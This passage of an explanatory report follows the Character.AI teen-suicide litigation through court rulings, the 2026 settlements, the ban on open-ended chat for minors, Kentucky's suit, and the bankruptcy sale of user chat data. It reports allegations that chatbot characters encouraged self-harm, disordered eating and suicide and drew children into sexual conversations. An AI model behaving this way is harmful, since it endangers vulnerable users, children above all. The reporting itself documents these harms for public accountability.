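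Conway kept the founders in the case provisionally. Neither lived in Florida, and Garcia conceded that the usual rules gave the court no power over them. Her lawyers argued that the two men had so dominated and misused Character Technologies that the court could treat them and the company as one. The amended complaint never used the legal term for this, "alter ego", but Conway found allegations that could conceivably support it. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence and allowed the founders to renew their challenge after 90 days. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers celebrated that the claims could go forward against the founders as well, but their opening summary didn't mention that the court had yet to settle whether it had power over them.

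### The attempt at an early appeal

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss normally can't appeal until the case ends. A federal statute allows an earlier appeal on a disputed question of law if the answer could end the case sooner, but the trial judge has to agree. Character Technologies asked Conway to send the speech question to the appeals court, and Google asked for the same on aiding and abetting.

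Like FIRE and NetChoice, two digital-rights organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported immediate review in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Conway refused to consider any of the four outside briefs, calling them unhelpful, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). Garcia's side conceded that the speech questions might be important or controversial but said that answering them early would do little to advance the case, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025).

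Conway denied the request for an immediate appeal in July. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals judges would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations and not just a point of law. Although the company argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, a ruling that the output is speech would still have left open whether this particular speech was protected and whether the design claims depended on it.

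Garcia had meanwhile filed a new complaint with more detail about the app's technical design and Google's alleged aiding and abetting, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). The parties settled before any appeals court reviewed the order.

### The same questions in later cases

A trial judge's order does not bind other courts, and in 2026 companies were still contesting each of its main points. In May, Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability. In June, in what appears to be the same case, the plaintiffs' response went further than anything Conway held. According to MLex's *Google can't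 hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026), they argued that the outputs of Google's Gemini chatbot "are not speech at all".

A federal court in Florida received similar arguments in a widow's lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responded that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Conway's finding of a duty based on foreseeable risk is an obvious precedent for her to cite, though the victim in her case was not the chatbot's user.

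In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations by its chatbot Bard. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes how Adams applied ordinary defamation precedents and put off the new questions about AI. Her ruling fits one of FIRE's arguments, that courts could not hear such cases if chatbot output were not speech. But it does little to help the companies, because people can be sued for defamatory speech.

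Conway did not rule on Section 230, the legal shield for services that host users' posts, and none of the arguments she described relied on it. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, went too far in saying that the defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases, though the idea behind that claim has some support. In a later case, *Bouck*, a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, according to the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). A company that helps create content has a much weaker claim to be merely hosting it. Like Conway's decision, *Bouck* was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, and Katten's lawyers cautioned that the appeals court might never affirm it.

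## How did the lawsuits end, and what followed?

Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Florida and Texas lawsuits, along with three others. No court had decided whether the allegations about sexual conversations were true. The company had stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s two months earlier, and in October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy. Its plan to sell the app started a new dispute over what would happen to users' chat records, including children's.

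### The settlements

Much less is on the public record about the Texas case than about Garcia's. The two families sued in December 2024, and the defendants agreed to settle thirteen months later, according to Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*. There is no known ruling on the families' claims from those thirteen months.

Plaintiffs had filed three more complaints against Character Technologies and Google in federal courts on 15 and 16 September 2025, some of them in Colorado. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports that the lawyers in one alleged that the programmers designed the app "in a manner that would abuse and molest children". That accusation goes further than a failure to filter sexual content, because it attributes the abuse to the app's design. No judge or jury tested the allegation.

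These three were probably the remaining cases in the January settlements. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google, and that the defendants also settled four cases in Texas, Colorado and New York.

The parties called the deal a "settlement in principle", which normally means that the two sides have agreed on the main terms but still have to work out and sign the full contract. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the parties did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. Companies and families often settle cases they think they could win, so the agreement is poor evidence either way about what the app did. A trial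 would have been expensive for both sides and could have shown a jury the company's internal documents and the children's full chat logs.

The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case after the agreement and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. That period ended in April 2026. The deal probably became final, since neither side is known to have reopened the case and Reuters described it in October as settled. There is no known public confirmation that the deal is final or that the defendants have paid.

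Nearly a week after the settlement became public, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had represented the families, issued a joint statement crediting the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety and teenagers, Duffy reported. The law firm's tone had changed sharply, since it had earlier asked a court to take the app offline. But parties often agree on such wording as part of a settlement, so the statement is weak evidence of whether the steps worked.

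The families had also asked the courts to make the company delete some models and, in Texas, shut down the app. The app stayed online after the settlement, and the company put its AI models up for sale with other assets later that year. So deletion doesn't seem to have been a general condition of the settlement, though the company might have retired some older models after it switched in 2024 to adapting open models.

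### Changes to the app

After Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI began by rewording its disclaimer and, by December, introducing a separate model for teenagers. The company also added parental controls and tools for responding to users who seemed at risk of self-harm.

These measures still let teenagers talk freely with characters. In October 2025 the company announced that it would ban these conversations for users under 18, and the ban took effect in November. It also introduced age verification to sort users into age brackets. Nolan links the decision to the growing number of lawsuits and to regulatory pressure, including an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, into how chatbots affect children and teenagers.

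The families' lawyers questioned how the company would carry out the ban and worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect children who had become emotionally dependent on a character. The Texas complaint gives some reason to take the second concern seriously, since J.F. allegedly became violent when his parents limited his screen time.

The evidence on the model for teenagers is discouraging. ParentsTogether Action's researchers recorded grooming conversations on minors' accounts in 2025, after the company had introduced that model. The model may still have reduced sexual content, but this is unknown because nobody had run the same test before the change.

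Ending open-ended chat for minors should work better because it does not rely on the model behaving well, but the company has to know which users are children. A ban based on stated ages would miss a child who claimed to be older, as B.R. presumably did. The age-verification system might catch such a child, but no figures are available on how many children it identifies or misses.

There is little independent evidence of how the app has behaved since the ban. Oberoi (2026) tried it in October 2026 and could not reproduce the kind of replies about self-harm described in a new court filing (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). This was one journalist's informal attempt, and it did not cover sexual content or test whether a child could get past the age checks.

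State officials were more sceptical. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general described the restrictions on minors as incomplete and possible to circumvent, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also pointed out that the company had adopted the restrictions voluntarily, so a new owner could reverse them. The announcement doesn't include a figure for how many minors were still getting through, but a new owner could lift the ban even if it has worked perfectly so far.

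### Kentucky's lawsuit

The settlements with the families did not stop states from suing. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI over child safety in January 2026, in a complaint with many specific allegations blacked out. On 7 October he filed an unredacted version, which Horwitz (2026) described for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

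Like the families, Kentucky calls the product defective and alleges that the company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. The newly visible examples date from 2025. In one, a character insulted a user unhappy with their appearance and encouraged disordered eating. In another, a character encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025 a user also emailed the company's help centre to report that a character had mocked them as a mentally ill child and urged them to kill themselves.

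The email may be the most useful of these for the state. The families' lawyers had argued largely from the app's output and the founders' earlier work at Google. A message to the help centre would show that someone had told the company about a particular dangerous reply, but one email would not show how common such replies were or what the company did next.

Horwitz's examples concern self-harm and eating, so they add little to the allegations about sexual content. It is also unclear how the conversations came about. The filing does not give every user's age, though Kentucky alleges that at least some were children. If any of those children were using accounts registered to minors, that would be further evidence that the teenage model was not enough to protect them.

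According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the attorneys general cited Kentucky's complaint for a figure of more than 21.6 million US accounts, which came from the company's own records. In a later filing, they said more than 2.1 million accounts were registered to minors. That is roughly one in ten, but the real share could be higher because children can claim to be adults. Some people may also have had more than one account, so neither figure is a count of users.

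Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the new filing, though it has said it prioritises users' safety. A Google spokesman said Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Google had said much the same in Florida, where the parties settled before any court decided whether this was true.

### Why the company filed for bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's new filing. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer that would keep the app running, and that it would wind the app down if it could not. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

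In a court application the next day, the company put its high costs first and said that potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators had added to the problem. The accounts support that order. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the technology outlet 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams:

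| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Spending on computing, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Spending on computing, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million in total |
| Highest revenue from subscriptions | $2.8 million a month |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million a month |
| Losses as of August 2026 | about $8–9 million a month |

The company's highest monthly revenue was only about half of its average monthly computing bill in 2025. By 2026 it had cut that bill to about $7 million a month, but this was still more than it had ever earned in a month, and it also had to pay staff and lawyers.

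*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged its business was unsustainable even without its legal costs, though it said those costs had contributed to the bankruptcy. The published figures do not list legal costs separately, so it is hard to tell how much sooner the company ran out of money because of the lawsuits. The lawsuits may also have hurt it indirectly. The ban on open-ended chat for minors could have reduced the number of users, and Adams said that many employees had left because they doubted the company's long-term prospects. But the company was losing money so quickly that it would have needed new investors or a buyer even without the lawsuits.

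### The attorneys general and the sale

The 40 attorneys general filed their notice in the bankruptcy court on 14 October, two days after the company's petition. Several states had begun investigating Character.AI after a 2024 wrongful death suit, evidently Garcia's, and the Illinois Attorney General said the states had identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. The attorneys general asked that any sale protect children and users' private conversations. They did not yet object to a particular deal but reserved the right to do so.

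The standard contract the company offered bidders in early November contained none of the nine conditions the states had requested, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm incorporated the day before, to make the opening bid for the app. The firm offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of the company's liabilities. The bankruptcy judge accepted this as the opening bid on condition that the company name the firm's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

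By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general and had formally objected. The proposed sale included users' chat histories, IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limit how it could reuse or resell the data. The attorneys general argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and chats users had written as minors. They asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations.

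California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the records included chats in which characters had drawn both children and adults into explicit sexual conversations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). If his allegation is true, the records on sale included the kind of evidence that the families had said only the defendants held.

The auction took place on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid that the company valued at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate package for $20 million, mainly a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

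The company also made a concession in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), saying that the buyer would not receive the accounts of under-18 users or any data associated with them. Adults' information would move with the app so that they could keep their accounts and chat histories.

This meets an important part of the states' demand, but the public wording may not cover children whom the company has wrongly classed as adults, or people who used the app as children and have since turned 18. J.F., for instance, was 17 when his mother sued in December 2024. He is now an adult, so the exclusion would not obviously apply to chats he had at 15. The company did not say in its announcement whether it would delete the minors' records it held back or preserve them as possible evidence.

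As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved either sale. It was due to consider both on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month. State regulators still opposed the deal.

The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with claims against the old company would generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds instead of from the buyer. A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against the company, but usually not a state's action to enforce its consumer-protection laws. Kentucky can therefore probably continue its case, though it may struggle to collect any money it wins.

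The same problem could affect the families if Character Technologies still owes them anything under the January settlements. Whether it does is not publicly known. The company had more than $50 million in debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The two winning bids would bring in at most about $45 million in cash, and secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are usually paid before other creditors. Google, which is not bankrupt, also joined the settlements, so what the families receive may depend on the share Google agreed to pay.
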